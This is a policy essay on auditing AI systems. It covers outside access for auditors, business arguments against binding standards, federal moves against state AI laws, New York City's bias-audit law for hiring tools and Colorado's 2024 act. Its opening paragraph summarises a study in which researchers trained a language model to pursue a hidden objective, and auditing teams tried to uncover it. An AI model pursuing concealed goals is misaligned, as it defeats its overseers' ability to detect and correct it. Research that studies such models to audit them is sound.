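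In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers and their collaborators trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four auditing teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the team that could only query the model failed. This supports the case for deeper access, but the test was small, with four teams and one model, and it can't separate the value of access to the internals from that of access to the training data.

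*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least black-box access. Black-box tests give concrete evidence of how the actual system behaves, work on any kind of model and carry fewer risks than deeper access. The two positions are compatible, because a law could guarantee black-box access for every consequential system and require more where the possible harm is severe or auditors find something suspicious in the first tests.

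### Whether audits displace stronger rules

The AI Now Institute wants more than better access. Five years after publishing its own proposal for impact assessments, it warned that audits and assessments were becoming the main policy for AI and displacing firmer limits on what companies may do. It still valued closer scrutiny of data and software, but it worried that large companies can absorb a required process as a business expense. Several had also built their own auditing tools, which gave them influence over what people regard as a proper audit.

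An audit may also test only whether a system works well, when the dispute is over whether anyone should use it. Selbst cites a satirical paper in which researchers applied audit frameworks to an imaginary algorithm that chose elderly people to turn into food, and verified that it was fair, accountable and transparent. *Outsider Oversight* describes a real case in which the face recognition company Clearview AI claimed to be 100 percent accurate for every demographic group under a civil liberties group's method. That claim did not address the objections to how Clearview had obtained images of people's faces, which had led to lawsuits in several places.

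Industry support for NIST's framework gives the objection some force. At a congressional hearing in 2022, Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce called prescriptive regulation premature and said, "We support voluntary frameworks like we see at NIST." The AI Now Institute quotes this as evidence that companies favour rules with little enforcement. The statement shows that the Chamber preferred voluntary frameworks, but not that Congress would have passed stricter rules if NIST's had not existed.

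Audits can also lead to limits on use. Raji and colleagues say outside investigations have contributed to voluntary moratoriums, recalls and successful lawsuits. Audits are most likely to displace limits if a legislature accepts an audit in place of a ban. If it sets the limit first, auditors can check whether companies obey. The AI Now Institute itself contrasts broad audits with narrower inspections by regulators, such as the Australian competition authority's examination of whether the travel website Trivago had breached a clear legal standard.

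Unequal resources are a harder problem. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute objected in 2023 that audits leave under-resourced third parties to police companies worth billions. A central fund would help pay for investigations, but a welfare-rights group would still have fewer engineers and lawyers than the company it was examining.

### The costs of participation, and the need for method and secrecy

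Consulting affected people well is difficult. Selbst notes that community groups often lack the money and the technical and legal knowledge to take part, and that there is no settled way to decide who speaks for a community. Repeated consultations also tire people out, especially if nothing changes. Under a rule that required only "consultation", a city could comply by holding one evening meeting about its benefits software, recording that twelve claimants came, and launching the system as planned.

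Paying claimants would make it more realistic for them to take part. If the city paid 20 claimants $200 a day for three days, it would spend $12,000. That would add 8% to the cost of the $150,000 thorough audit in the earlier illustration, and 80% to the cost of the $15,000 minimal one. The claimants might also need an independent technical adviser. The city could show that the consultation mattered by publishing what the claimants asked for, what the city changed in response and why it rejected the rest. Claimants may still disagree with one another. Some might accept more errors in exchange for faster payments, and somebody would have to decide whose preference to follow.

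Outside auditors need a sound method as well as independence and good intentions. *Outsider Oversight* reports a study in which food inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60 percent of the time about how to apply the health code. Training and peer review made their judgements more accurate and consistent. Outside AI auditors would probably face similar problems. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) finds that few existing resources cover both how an organisation builds a system and what results the system produces. It presents a prototype process for outside assessors and reports initial tests. Supporters of outside scrutiny therefore have good reason to want some of the same criteria and training as supporters of accredited auditing.

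Companies also have legitimate secrets, and claimants' records are private, but auditors can examine a system without taking a copy. For its face recognition tests, NIST has companies run their models through a special interface. Casper and colleagues suggest similar remote tools for deeper access, along with secure rooms and legal duties of confidentiality. Reports can also omit confidential details, as the Food and Drug Administration's public summaries of medical devices' safety and effectiveness do.

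Full publication might make assessments less informative. Selbst expects that companies would write vaguely if competitors and critics could read them. He suggests that regulators could see the full assessments and publish what they learn. The public would then have to trust regulators not to become too close to the industry, which is one reason to give accredited outsiders access as well.

### What this would change in a standard based on the AI RMF

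A legislature could keep the AI RMF's structure for inventories, testing and monitoring while taking some decisions away from the company. The main changes would be:

| Matter | Under the AI RMF | With outside scrutiny |
|---|---|---|
| List of harms | The company identifies them, with input from others | Affected people can propose additions, and an outside body can require them |
| Consultation | MEASURE 1.3 makes it depend on the company's risk tolerance | The company must consult when a system could seriously affect people |
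| Incidents | MANAGE 4.3 calls for telling affected communities | The company also reports them to a national system, which accepts complaints from anyone |
| Access | A voluntary framework can't compel it | Accredited outsiders can examine the system, data and records |

People who hold this view would deny that a company can settle what is acceptable by documenting its own risk tolerance, or that completing a process gives it permission to use a system. Under this approach, a regulator could overrule the organisation's decision under MANAGE 1.1, and the law could prohibit some uses whatever the audit found.

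These changes would also affect what the company measures. The city's limit for its benefits software applied to how often honest claimants in each group ranked near the top of the list. Claimants might say they worry more about going without money during an investigation than about their place on the list. The outside body could then require the city to measure how many honest families lose payments, and for how long. If the city found that a typical family waited six weeks, it could keep paying people until an investigator found evidence of fraud, a remedy it would not have found by adjusting the ranking.

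## The case against a fixed bar

NIST profiles, testable criteria and outside investigators would all require more of the companies that build and use AI. Many businesses, and the US administration since 2025, think a binding standard would come too early or do more harm than good. *Impact Assessments*, a paper published by the human-resources software maker Workday with the consultancy Access Partnership, sets out the businesses' argument. Workday wants companies to examine their AI systems, but it opposes laws that would make them hire outside auditors before the field has agreed on standards.

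The four main arguments against a fixed bar concern measurement, context, cost and speed. The measurement argument, if correct, is a good reason to reject a fixed bar, but not necessarily a rule that makes companies disclose their tests.

### Measuring AI risk is still hard

NIST provides much of the evidence for the first argument. Its *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the AI RMF, acknowledges that there is no consensus on robust ways to measure AI risk. Measures can be too simple, companies can game them, and they can miss differences between the groups a system affects. Laboratory results may not hold in real use, and some risks grow after release as the system changes.

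If a law fixes a test under these conditions, it requires companies to meet a poor measure. Suppose hiring software had to select women at at least 0.8 times the rate for men. Alder's software would pass with its ratio of 0.93, and the company would have no reason to look further. The older women, whom it selects at 0.63 times the men's rate, might be worse off than before, because Alder could answer their complaints by saying that its software had passed.

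A fixed limit can also block an improvement. Suppose the city's caseworkers, choosing by hand, investigate honest claimants born abroad at twice the rate of other honest claimants, while the software investigates them at 1.5 times the rate. A legal limit of 1.25 would ban the software and leave the caseworkers' higher ratio in place. NIST notes that judging a system that assists or replaces people requires a human baseline, which is difficult to establish.

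These are good objections to a single number that settles the outcome, but not to a rule that makes a company report results for several groups, describe its test data and compare the software with the people it replaces. A legislature can also use a rough number to start an inquiry, as US regulators do with the four-fifths rule. The city could then defend its 1.5 by showing that the caseworkers did worse. Poor measurement is also no reason to assume that a system is harmless. NIST says that being unable to measure a risk does not imply that the risk is high or low.

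### A single limit for many uses

The same error rate can do very different amounts of harm. If a city's software flags 1 percent of 20,000 honest claimants for fraud, 200 people face an investigation. If a bank's software stops 1 percent of a million honest card payments, it interrupts 10,000 of them, but most customers can fix the problem by replying to a text message. NIST calls the acceptable level of risk "highly contextual" for this reason. It adds that a company building on someone else's model may not realise that its use creates risks the developer never considered.

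This argument defeats a universal pass mark, but a regulator could still set a different pass mark for each use through profiles. It is weak against rules on independence, because an auditor whose fee depends on a good result is a problem in both hospitals and banks.

Fitting rules to each context also produces more sets of rules, which conflicts with another business demand. Workday asks policymakers to avoid "a patchwork of inconsistent requirements". The two demands are compatible only if the rules vary by use but not by place, so that a hiring tool faces the same test in every state.

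### What compliance costs

In July 2025, the California Privacy Protection Agency voted to require many businesses to carry out cybersecurity audits and risk assessments, and to give consumers rights over automated decisions. Its *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* puts the total cost at $4.8 billion over ten years for 52,326 businesses.

| Cost | Small business | Typical business |
|---|---|---|
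| Initial | $6,058 to $38,225 | $6,058 to $65,312 |
| Each year after that | $16,377 | $20,431 |

A small business would pay $16,377 per year, about 80 percent of the $20,431 a typical business would pay. The smaller amount is 0.8 percent of revenue for a firm that brings in $2 million, while the larger is 0.04 percent for a firm that brings in $50 million. The smaller firm would therefore pay 20 times as much relative to its revenue.

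The state forecast these figures before any business had complied. Behnke, Chang and colleagues prepared the original analysis for the agency, *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment* (2024). The California Chamber of Commerce objected to both the draft rules and the analysis, arguing that they exceeded the agency's legal authority (CalChamber, 2025). The agency then narrowed the rules significantly (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations*, 2025) and issued its final figures in August 2025. They cover 24,667 firms above a revenue threshold and 27,659 that meet other criteria.

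The estimates are hard to reconcile. Spread evenly, $4.8 billion comes to about $92,000 per business over ten years, but a typical business's yearly costs alone would add up to $204,000 over that period. Presumably many businesses face only some of the duties. The agency also estimated that a less strict alternative would cost $7.8 billion, more than the rules themselves, which suggests the two estimates rest on different assumptions.

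The figures also don't isolate the cost of assessing an AI system, because they include cybersecurity audits. The only benefit the agency says it quantified is a reduction in cybercrime, so the estimated benefits of $282 billion over ten years don't show whether assessments prevent discrimination.

The cost argument is the most general of the four because it applies to any binding duty, whether or not the duty sets a pass mark. But a precise rule can be cheaper for a small firm than a vague one, because the firm can run a published test without paying a lawyer to work out what "reasonable" means. A vendor can also test its software once and share the results with every customer. Exempting small firms would be simple but risky, because a company with ten employees can sell software that ranks a million applicants. Scaling the required work to the number of people affected and how badly a mistake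 could hurt them would make more sense.

### Standards that arrive too late

Technical standards typically take years of consensus-building, according to Workday, but developers often replace a model within months. A test designed for chatbots may miss what an AI agent can do with access to a bank account. Europe's standards bodies missed their deadline for the AI Act, which supports the complaint that standards are slow. However, Workday was writing before New York City's hiring law took effect, when international work on AI standards was at an early stage. ISO has since published AI standards, though none sets a pass mark for a model.

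Some parts of a standard go out of date faster than others. A list of test questions may be useless after a year, but a rule that auditors can't own shares in the companies they audit would still make sense in twenty. A legislature can put the lasting rules in the statute and let an agency update the tests. Waiting for the technology to settle is a poor alternative, because AI may still be changing just as fast in five years.

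### Letting companies assess themselves

Workday would prefer that companies write their own impact assessments instead. Workday shares the concern that companies can shop around for a favourable auditor, and adds that non-disclosure agreements may stop auditors from learning from each other's work. Many companies already assess their handling of personal data, so the process is familiar. Most importantly for Workday, the assessments don't depend on technical standards.

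Congress considered a similar approach in 2022. The American Data Privacy and Protection Act dropped a requirement for third-party audits but kept impact assessments, which companies would have submitted to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). A House committee approved the bill by 53 votes to 2, but it never became law.

Workday has a commercial interest here, because employers use its software in hiring. But it accepts that audits work well in privacy and cybersecurity, where standards are mature, and it expects AI standards to mature too. It also suggests that policymakers may want "regulatory backstops" behind companies' own assessments.

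A company that assesses itself doesn't even need to find a lenient auditor. A regulator can serve as a backstop only if it can prove that an assessment was inadequate, which is difficult without a standard. A flexible duty with no minimum standard therefore gives companies the same incentive to do superficial work as an audit requirement that doesn't define the audit.

The law could instead specify what evidence a company must keep, without setting the result it must reach. Alder could choose its own limit, but it would have to record that limit before testing, list the groups it compared and those it left out, and keep its test data. A regulator could then prove a breach by pointing to a missing record, even if nobody agreed on the right ratio. This would answer most of the objections about measurement and context. But Alder could still set a limit of 0.5 and sell its software openly, so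 someone outside the company would need the power to see the record and object.

### The executive order against state AI laws

President Trump made some of the same arguments in an executive order of December 11, 2025, which appears in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He gave three reasons for acting against state AI laws:

- A patchwork of 50 regimes makes compliance harder, particularly for start-ups.
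- State laws increasingly make companies build "ideological bias" into their models. Trump's example was Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which he said might force models to produce false results.
- Some states regulate conduct beyond their own borders.

He wanted Congress to replace state rules with a "minimally burdensome national standard". The complaint that state rules form a patchwork is an argument for uniformity, and a strict national audit standard would be as uniform as a light one.

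The complaint about false results applies more to requirements to change outcomes than to audits. If a law makes Alder report a ratio of 0.63, its software can keep producing the same results. A minimum ratio might lead Alder to change them, but the new results would be hard to call false, because choosing whom to interview is a decision and not a fact. The complaint is stronger if software predicts something that people can later check, such as whether a borrower will repay, and the lender shifts the predictions to make groups look equal.

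Trump's executive order on state AI laws can't repeal them. They remain enforceable unless a court or Congress acts, as ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) explains. The order told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list "onerous" ones. States with laws on that list would lose access to some federal broadband money. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national reporting standard that would override state ones, and the Federal Trade Commission was to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state AI laws. ZwillGen, a law firm, expected bias testing and impact assessment requirements to be among the targets.

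Trump also asked his advisers to draft legislation, but told them it should not override otherwise lawful state rules on child safety or on how states themselves buy and use AI. Even if Congress passed that legislation, a state could therefore still require audits of the benefits software its agencies use.

The Commerce list and the FTC's statement were due on March 11, 2026, but neither had appeared by late April, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026). Meanwhile, the Justice Department had joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's 2024 act. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* called this the administration's first move in court against state power to regulate AI. Colorado agreed to pause enforcement, and its legislature replaced the act in May before any court had ruled.

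In July the FTC (2026) asked for comments on a draft statement under which a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted" (overridden by federal law even though Congress never said so) where it conflicts with federal regulation. Courts have not yet tested this theory. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption of State AI* (2026), state duties on transparency and risk management could arguably survive preemption, although the FTC might argue that they obstruct the purpose of federal law. EPIC and the digital-rights group EFF (2026) replied that the agency has no power to override state AI laws that Congress has left in place.

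The order did not stop the states from legislating. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging* (2026) reported in June that states had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025. Lawmakers did retreat from broad laws that would have held developers responsible for bias, but largely because governors had considered earlier attempts too burdensome for the industry. The cost argument may therefore have influenced state law more through governors than through the federal order.

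By late November 2026, Congress had not passed a law overriding state AI rules, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Democrats had just won majorities in both houses. In its client note *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale predicted a sharp rise in state and federal legislation.

The leading House bill, the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in three areas, including third-party auditing. It would not block rules for organisations that use AI, so a state could still make an employer audit its hiring software. One of the bill's two sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, now wants it to set only a minimum, leaving more protective state laws in force. Somebody would then have to decide whether a state's audit was stricter than the federal one, which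 would be difficult if neither law defined what an audit must include.

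## New York City's bias audits and whether a prescribed test is enough

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, specifies which groups an audit of an employer's hiring software must compare and which ratio it must report. The law's results should show whether a precise legal test is enough to prevent minimal audits, and researchers have examined this law more closely than any other of its kind.

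### What the law requires

The law covers "automated employment decision tools", meaning software that uses AI, statistical modelling or similar techniques to score, rank or classify people for hiring or promotion. To be covered, the software must also "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. According to the law firm DLA Piper's client note *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), this happens in three situations: the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on human judgement or other factors.

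An employer that uses such a tool has three duties:

- Every year, it must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias by race, ethnicity and sex.
- It must post a summary of the results on its website.
- It must give candidates ten days' notice that it will use the tool, and tell them which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses.

The notice must also explain how to request a different selection process. The employer can refuse the request unless another law, such as a disability law, entitles the candidate to an alternative.

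The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law and takes complaints, according to its *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, although the law doesn't specify whether a violation is counted per tool, per applicant or per job posting. In the earlier illustration, a penalty of about this size made a thorough audit the cheaper choice if the chance of being caught was above roughly a quarter.

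### The impact ratio and what it leaves out

If a tool selects 40 of 100 applicants in one group and 24 of 80 in another, the selection rates are 40 percent and 30 percent, and the impact ratio is 30/40, or 0.75. The auditor calculates this ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, dividing by the highest rate. A ratio of 0.75 is below the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. The employer can publish the result and keep using the tool, although a rejected applicant could still sue under other discrimination laws.

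Some tools give each applicant a score instead of selecting anyone. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, which may be far from the score an employer requires. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, so the published audit shows a ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 16 of them are men, the interview rates are 16 percent for men and 4 percent for women, a ratio of 0.25.

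The rules also let auditors pool data from several employers and several kinds of job. This can hide bias completely, as in this invented example with 100 men and 100 women applying for each job:

| Job | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 40 | 20 | 0.50 |
| Receptionist | 20 | 40 | 0.50 |
| Both jobs pooled | 60 of 200 | 60 of 200 | 1.00 |

A Stanford study found that hiring tools can pass bias audits while still discriminating by race and role, as Dunham (2026) reported in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*.

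Even a correct ratio for a single job doesn't measure whether the tool predicts who will do that job well. A tool that chose applicants at random would usually score close to 1 if the groups were large. The test also doesn't cover disability, age, pregnancy or religion. Auditors may leave out any racial or ethnic group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, and Wright and colleagues found that reports omitted 20 percent of ratios for this reason, mostly those of Indigenous groups. The law doesn't require a ratio for human recruiters, so an applicant who reads that a tool scored 0.75 can't tell whether a person would treat her any better.

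Beyond the formula, the auditor has a lot of discretion. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that the rules leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An audit can exclude particular periods of hiring data as long as the report discloses the choice.

### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no public register and some employers replaced each old audit with the new one. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, each audit covering one tool and one type of position.

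Auditors applied the precise formula inconsistently. They are supposed to divide each group's rate by the highest rate, so no ratio should exceed 1, but 54 percent of the audits contained at least one that did. This was generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. In some tables, the selection rate didn't match the numbers of applicants and selections printed beside it.

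The data were a bigger weakness. When an employer has too few hiring records for a statistically meaningful audit, the rules allow "test data" instead, and 16 percent of the reports used them. In one case the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function, which would tend to produce good ratios regardless of how the tool treated real people.

Many applicants also don't disclose their race or sex, and 83 percent of the audits lacked this information for some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the missing data could affect the results. In the example above, suppose another 20 applicants had disclosed nothing. If all 20 belonged to the second group and the tool rejected them all, that group's selection rate would be 24/100, or 24 percent. If it selected them all, the rate would be 44/100, or 44 percent. Since the first group's rate is 40 percent,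 the ratio could range from 0.60 to 1.10.

When Gerchick and colleagues did this for the real audits, they found that 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. That is close to a worst case, since it assumes that everyone with missing data belongs to one group. If those applicants were distributed like the ones who answered, the figure would fall to 28 percent. Either way, a published ratio of 0.85 is much less reassuring than it looks. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" its standards even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants.

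### Why a missing audit proves little

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search for the audits and notices of 391 employers. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined job seeker might. The researchers then checked what the students found and emailed employers to ask about any documents the students had missed. They confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had published both.

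The other employers did not necessarily break the law. An employer with nothing on its website might use no such tool, might not have heard of the law, might have decided that its tool was exempt, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might also have hidden an unfavourable audit, sent its notice by email, or posted the documents where nobody could find them. Only some of these are violations. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't identify the ones that don't.

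The definition of a covered tool causes much of this uncertainty. Suppose two employers rent the same software. The first gives the software's score 40 percent of the weight, and interviews and experience 30 percent each. The law applies because the score counts for more than any other factor. The second gives interviews 40 percent and the score 30 percent, so it needs no audit. Applicants can't see the weights and have no formal way to challenge an employer's decision that the law doesn't apply to it.

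Employers seem to use this freedom. Of the 26 that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another employer published an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that its tool was not covered.

The students' search has limits. The sample was mostly employers that hire Cornell graduates, the law was only a few months old, and the students didn't submit applications, so they couldn't see notices that employers send after someone applies. But Gerchick and colleagues searched for over a year and found audits for only about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies.

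The law may have discouraged some employers from using the tools, which a count of audits wouldn't show. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some had stopped using them altogether, even though the city wasn't enforcing the law. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used the tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Whether applicants benefited depends on how fairly people made the decisions instead, which nobody measured.

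Wright and colleagues also suspected that employers were withholding bad results. Only nine of the 386 ratios in their reports were below 0.8, whereas auditors in a companion study thought that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market would violate the four-fifths rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Employers have a motive to withhold a low ratio, because publishing it could help a federal agency or a rejected applicant build a case against them.

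Gerchick and colleagues' larger collection is compatible with this finding, even though 53 percent of its audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. Wright and colleagues' 13 distinct reports averaged about 30 ratios each, and nine of the 386 ratios were below 0.8. If low ratios were scattered at random at that rate, about half of all reports of that size would include at least one. Both findings also suggest that employers don't hide every unfavourable result, although neither study can show how many audits remain unpublished.

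### What the auditors said

The companion study, *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), explains what happened before a report was published. It draws on interviews with 16 auditors and other experts between July and December 2023. Most interviewees liked the law's intentions, but they agreed that it wasn't a very effective way to audit hiring tools.

Getting the data was often the hardest part of an audit. The law puts its duties on employers, but the software vendors that supply most of the tools hold much of the information and may be outside the city's jurisdiction. One auditor called the vendor "our only adversarial or third party". Some vendors refused to share data they considered sensitive or proprietary, and non-disclosure agreements blocked other requests.

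The rules forbid auditors to guess applicants' race or sex, but interviewees said that people still inferred both from names. One client had no data on gender and assumed that half its applicants were women, as in the national population. The rules also gave so little guidance on sampling that, as one auditor pointed out, someone acting in bad faith could easily pick the rows that gave "stellar results". A ratio calculated from those rows would be arithmetically correct but would not show whether the tool was biased.

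Interviewees blamed lobbying by vendors and large employers for the narrow definition of a covered tool. When the city consulted on its final rules, civil-society groups often asked it to drop the words "substantially assist", warning that employers would use them to declare themselves exempt. Industry groups wanted to keep the words, and the city kept them.

The law requires an independent auditor but sets no qualifications, and the interviewees disagreed about what independence meant. In some early audits, the auditor was another department of the same employer. Many auditors worked for clients they already knew. Some interviewees thought an auditor should never advise a client on fixing bias, while others said that working closely with clients on their data made the audit better.

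The study is small, and those who accepted one of its 42 invitations may not be typical. Some also sell advice on AI and might gain from broader rules. Still, several saw a benefit in preparing for an audit, which made some companies write down how they used AI and gave staff outside the technical teams a reason to question it. Wright and colleagues likewise think the law is most likely to help by making employers consider whether they need the tools.

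### How the city checked compliance

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review concluding that the DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 was "ineffective".

The DCWP relied mainly on complaints, but applicants had trouble making them. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's information line, and 75 percent of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law. A low number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers were complying.

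The DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. City staff had not followed their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

These 17 are potential violations, and one company may account for several. But if all 17 were real, the city caught only about 6 percent of the problems in reports it had reviewed. All 32 companies had published something, so the comparison doesn't cover employers that published nothing.

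The DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising to route complaints properly, review audits more carefully, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to research why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations that no one had reported. Wright and colleagues say the law gives the city no power to investigate proactively. The Comptroller disagreed, according to Timko and Schmidt, who work for DCI Consulting Group, a firm that sells these audits.

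In 2026, Sam Levine, who had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over the DCWP, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani expanded its budget and staff. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), published in November, describes a new Research and Analytics Division for complex, data-driven investigations and lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early priorities. It advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that the city was developing a more concrete strategy for regulating how AI affects workers and consumers. These developments suggest that employers will face closer scrutiny, but they don't yet show that the audits have improved.

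### Which failures a broader framework would have cured

New York City's bias audit law prescribes a narrow test, lets employers decide whether it covers them, and has been weakly enforced. A broader framework such as the AI RMF would have helped mainly with the narrow test.

Under the AI RMF, an employer would have to demonstrate that its tool was valid, which it could not do for a lottery. It would also have to document its test data, which would make it harder to present random scores as evidence, and its fairness evaluation could cover more than race and sex. The criteria that Lam and colleagues wrote for New York already add some of this to the legal test. But the AI RMF has no pass mark either, so an employer could document the 0.75 and keep using the tool.

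Some of the test's weaknesses could be fixed by making it more precise rather than broader. The city could require a ratio for each type of job, calculated at the score the employer uses, with a range that allows for missing data. A general instruction to evaluate fairness would not guarantee any of these, and it would make audits harder to compare. Gerchick and colleagues could find ratios above 1 and recalculate the effect of missing data because every auditor was supposed to report the same figures. Under a flexible framework, two companies' reports might have no figure in common.

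A broader framework would not improve coverage if employers could still decide that it didn't apply to them. Wright and colleagues would define a covered tool by its purpose, so that any software producing a score or ranking from job seekers' data would count, however much weight the employer gave the result. Both employers in the earlier example would need an audit. The city could also require every large employer to file either an audit or a signed statement that it uses no such tool. Filing neither would then be a violation, and the city could check the statements against vendors' customer lists.

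A broader framework might even make enforcement harder. City staff missed possible problems with data, independence and public posting in reports they reviewed. Judging whether a company had adequately considered its tool's effects on disabled applicants would take more time and expertise. A central register, which both research teams recommend, would help more because the DCWP could immediately see whose audit was late or missing.

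Wright and colleagues also suggest setting a minimum impact ratio, even if the number is arbitrary. On its own, a minimum could make the secrecy worse. An employer whose tool scores 0.75 already risks a lawsuit by publishing the result. If the legal minimum were 0.8, it would also have to stop using the tool, which would give it even more reason to decide that the law didn't cover its software. The city would therefore need to settle who must file an audit, and check that they do, before a minimum could help much.

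## Whether a legal duty to follow a process framework improves assessments

New York City's law prescribes a single calculation. A legislature can instead require companies to follow a process for finding and reducing risks, and name a framework such as the AI RMF as an example of a good one. Colorado and Texas both wrote NIST's work into statutes, but Colorado replaced its act before anyone could enforce it, and Texas gave NIST's guidance a very small role. No study has yet measured whether organisations that follow the AI RMF do less harm than those that don't. The best evidence on mandatory processes comes from governments' own use of AI and from older rules on factory pollution and computer security.

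### How a statute gives a framework legal force

The most direct method is to require companies by law to run a risk programme and to judge that programme against the framework. A company without a programme then breaks the law even if its software has harmed nobody.

A legislature can also create a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care. If a company has taken certain steps, the court assumes that it was careful unless the regulator produces evidence of carelessness.

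An affirmative defense lets a company escape liability for a violation if it proves that it qualifies. The law might require it to show, for instance, that it followed a named framework and fixed the problem itself.

Suppose a state attorney general sues Alder over its treatment of older women, and Alder's risk programme is a policy it copied from another company.

| Device | Where the case starts | Who has to prove what |
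|---|---|---|
| Duty | Alder may have broken the law by having a poor programme | The attorney general proves that the programme is inadequate |
| Presumption | The court assumes that Alder took reasonable care | The attorney general proves that it did not |
| Affirmative defense | Alder is liable for a proven violation unless it qualifies | Alder proves that it meets the conditions |

A copied policy helps Alder most under a presumption, because the attorney general has to investigate whether staff followed it, and least under a defense, because Alder would have to show that they did.

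A defense can also reduce a company's fear of what it might find. Suppose Birch's software has a fault that breaks the law, costs $400,000 to fix and carries a $500,000 penalty, and that Birch must report any discrimination it discovers. If Birch looks for the fault and finds it, it pays $900,000. If it doesn't look, it pays that only if the regulator finds the fault, so looking is never cheaper. Now suppose the law waives the penalty for companies that find and fix their own violations. Looking then costs $400,000, which is cheaper than not looking if the regulator has more than a 44 percent chance of finding the fault (400,000/900,000). Few regulators inspect that often, so even with the defense a company needs some other reason to look.

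### What Colorado required in 2024

Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) used all three devices. It covered AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, important decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing, health care and government services. It required organisations using such a system, called "deployers", to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination.

Most deployers also had to run a risk management programme that was "reasonable considering" the deployer's size, the nature of its systems, the sensitivity of its data, and the guidance in the latest version of the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 or another recognised framework at least as strict as the act. The act did not require a company to meet MEASURE 2.11 or any other AI RMF subcategory, so an attorney general would have had to argue that leaving one out was unreasonable for a company of that kind.

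The impact assessment had its own list of contents, separate from the AI RMF:

- the system's purpose, intended uses, setting and benefits
- any known or reasonably foreseeable risks of discrimination, and what the deployer had done about them
- the kinds of data that go into the system, and its outputs
- the kinds of data the deployer used to customise it, if any
- any metrics used to evaluate its performance, and its known limitations
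- any steps to tell people about the system
- monitoring after launch, and safeguards for users

The deployer had to repeat the assessment every year and within 90 days of a substantial change to the system. The deployer also had to check annually that the system was not causing discrimination.

The second item would have been the hardest for an employer using Alder's software to satisfy with a memo. The act's definition of discrimination included age, so the employer could not have considered only sex, as Alder did. The fifth item was much weaker. It required "any metrics used", so an employer that had used one poor metric could simply name it. The whole list applied only to what the deployer reasonably knew or could find out. The act did not specify how many applicants to test, limit the gap between groups or require an outside assessor, so an employer could have answered all seven items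 in two pages.

The act made a poor assessment easier for a regulator to see than New York's law does. The attorney general could demand any assessment within 90 days, and the deployer had to keep the records for at least three years after it stopped using the system. A developer such as Alder had to give its customers documents describing how it had evaluated the software for discrimination before selling it. The public would have seen less, because assessments that the attorney general obtained were exempt from the state's open records law.

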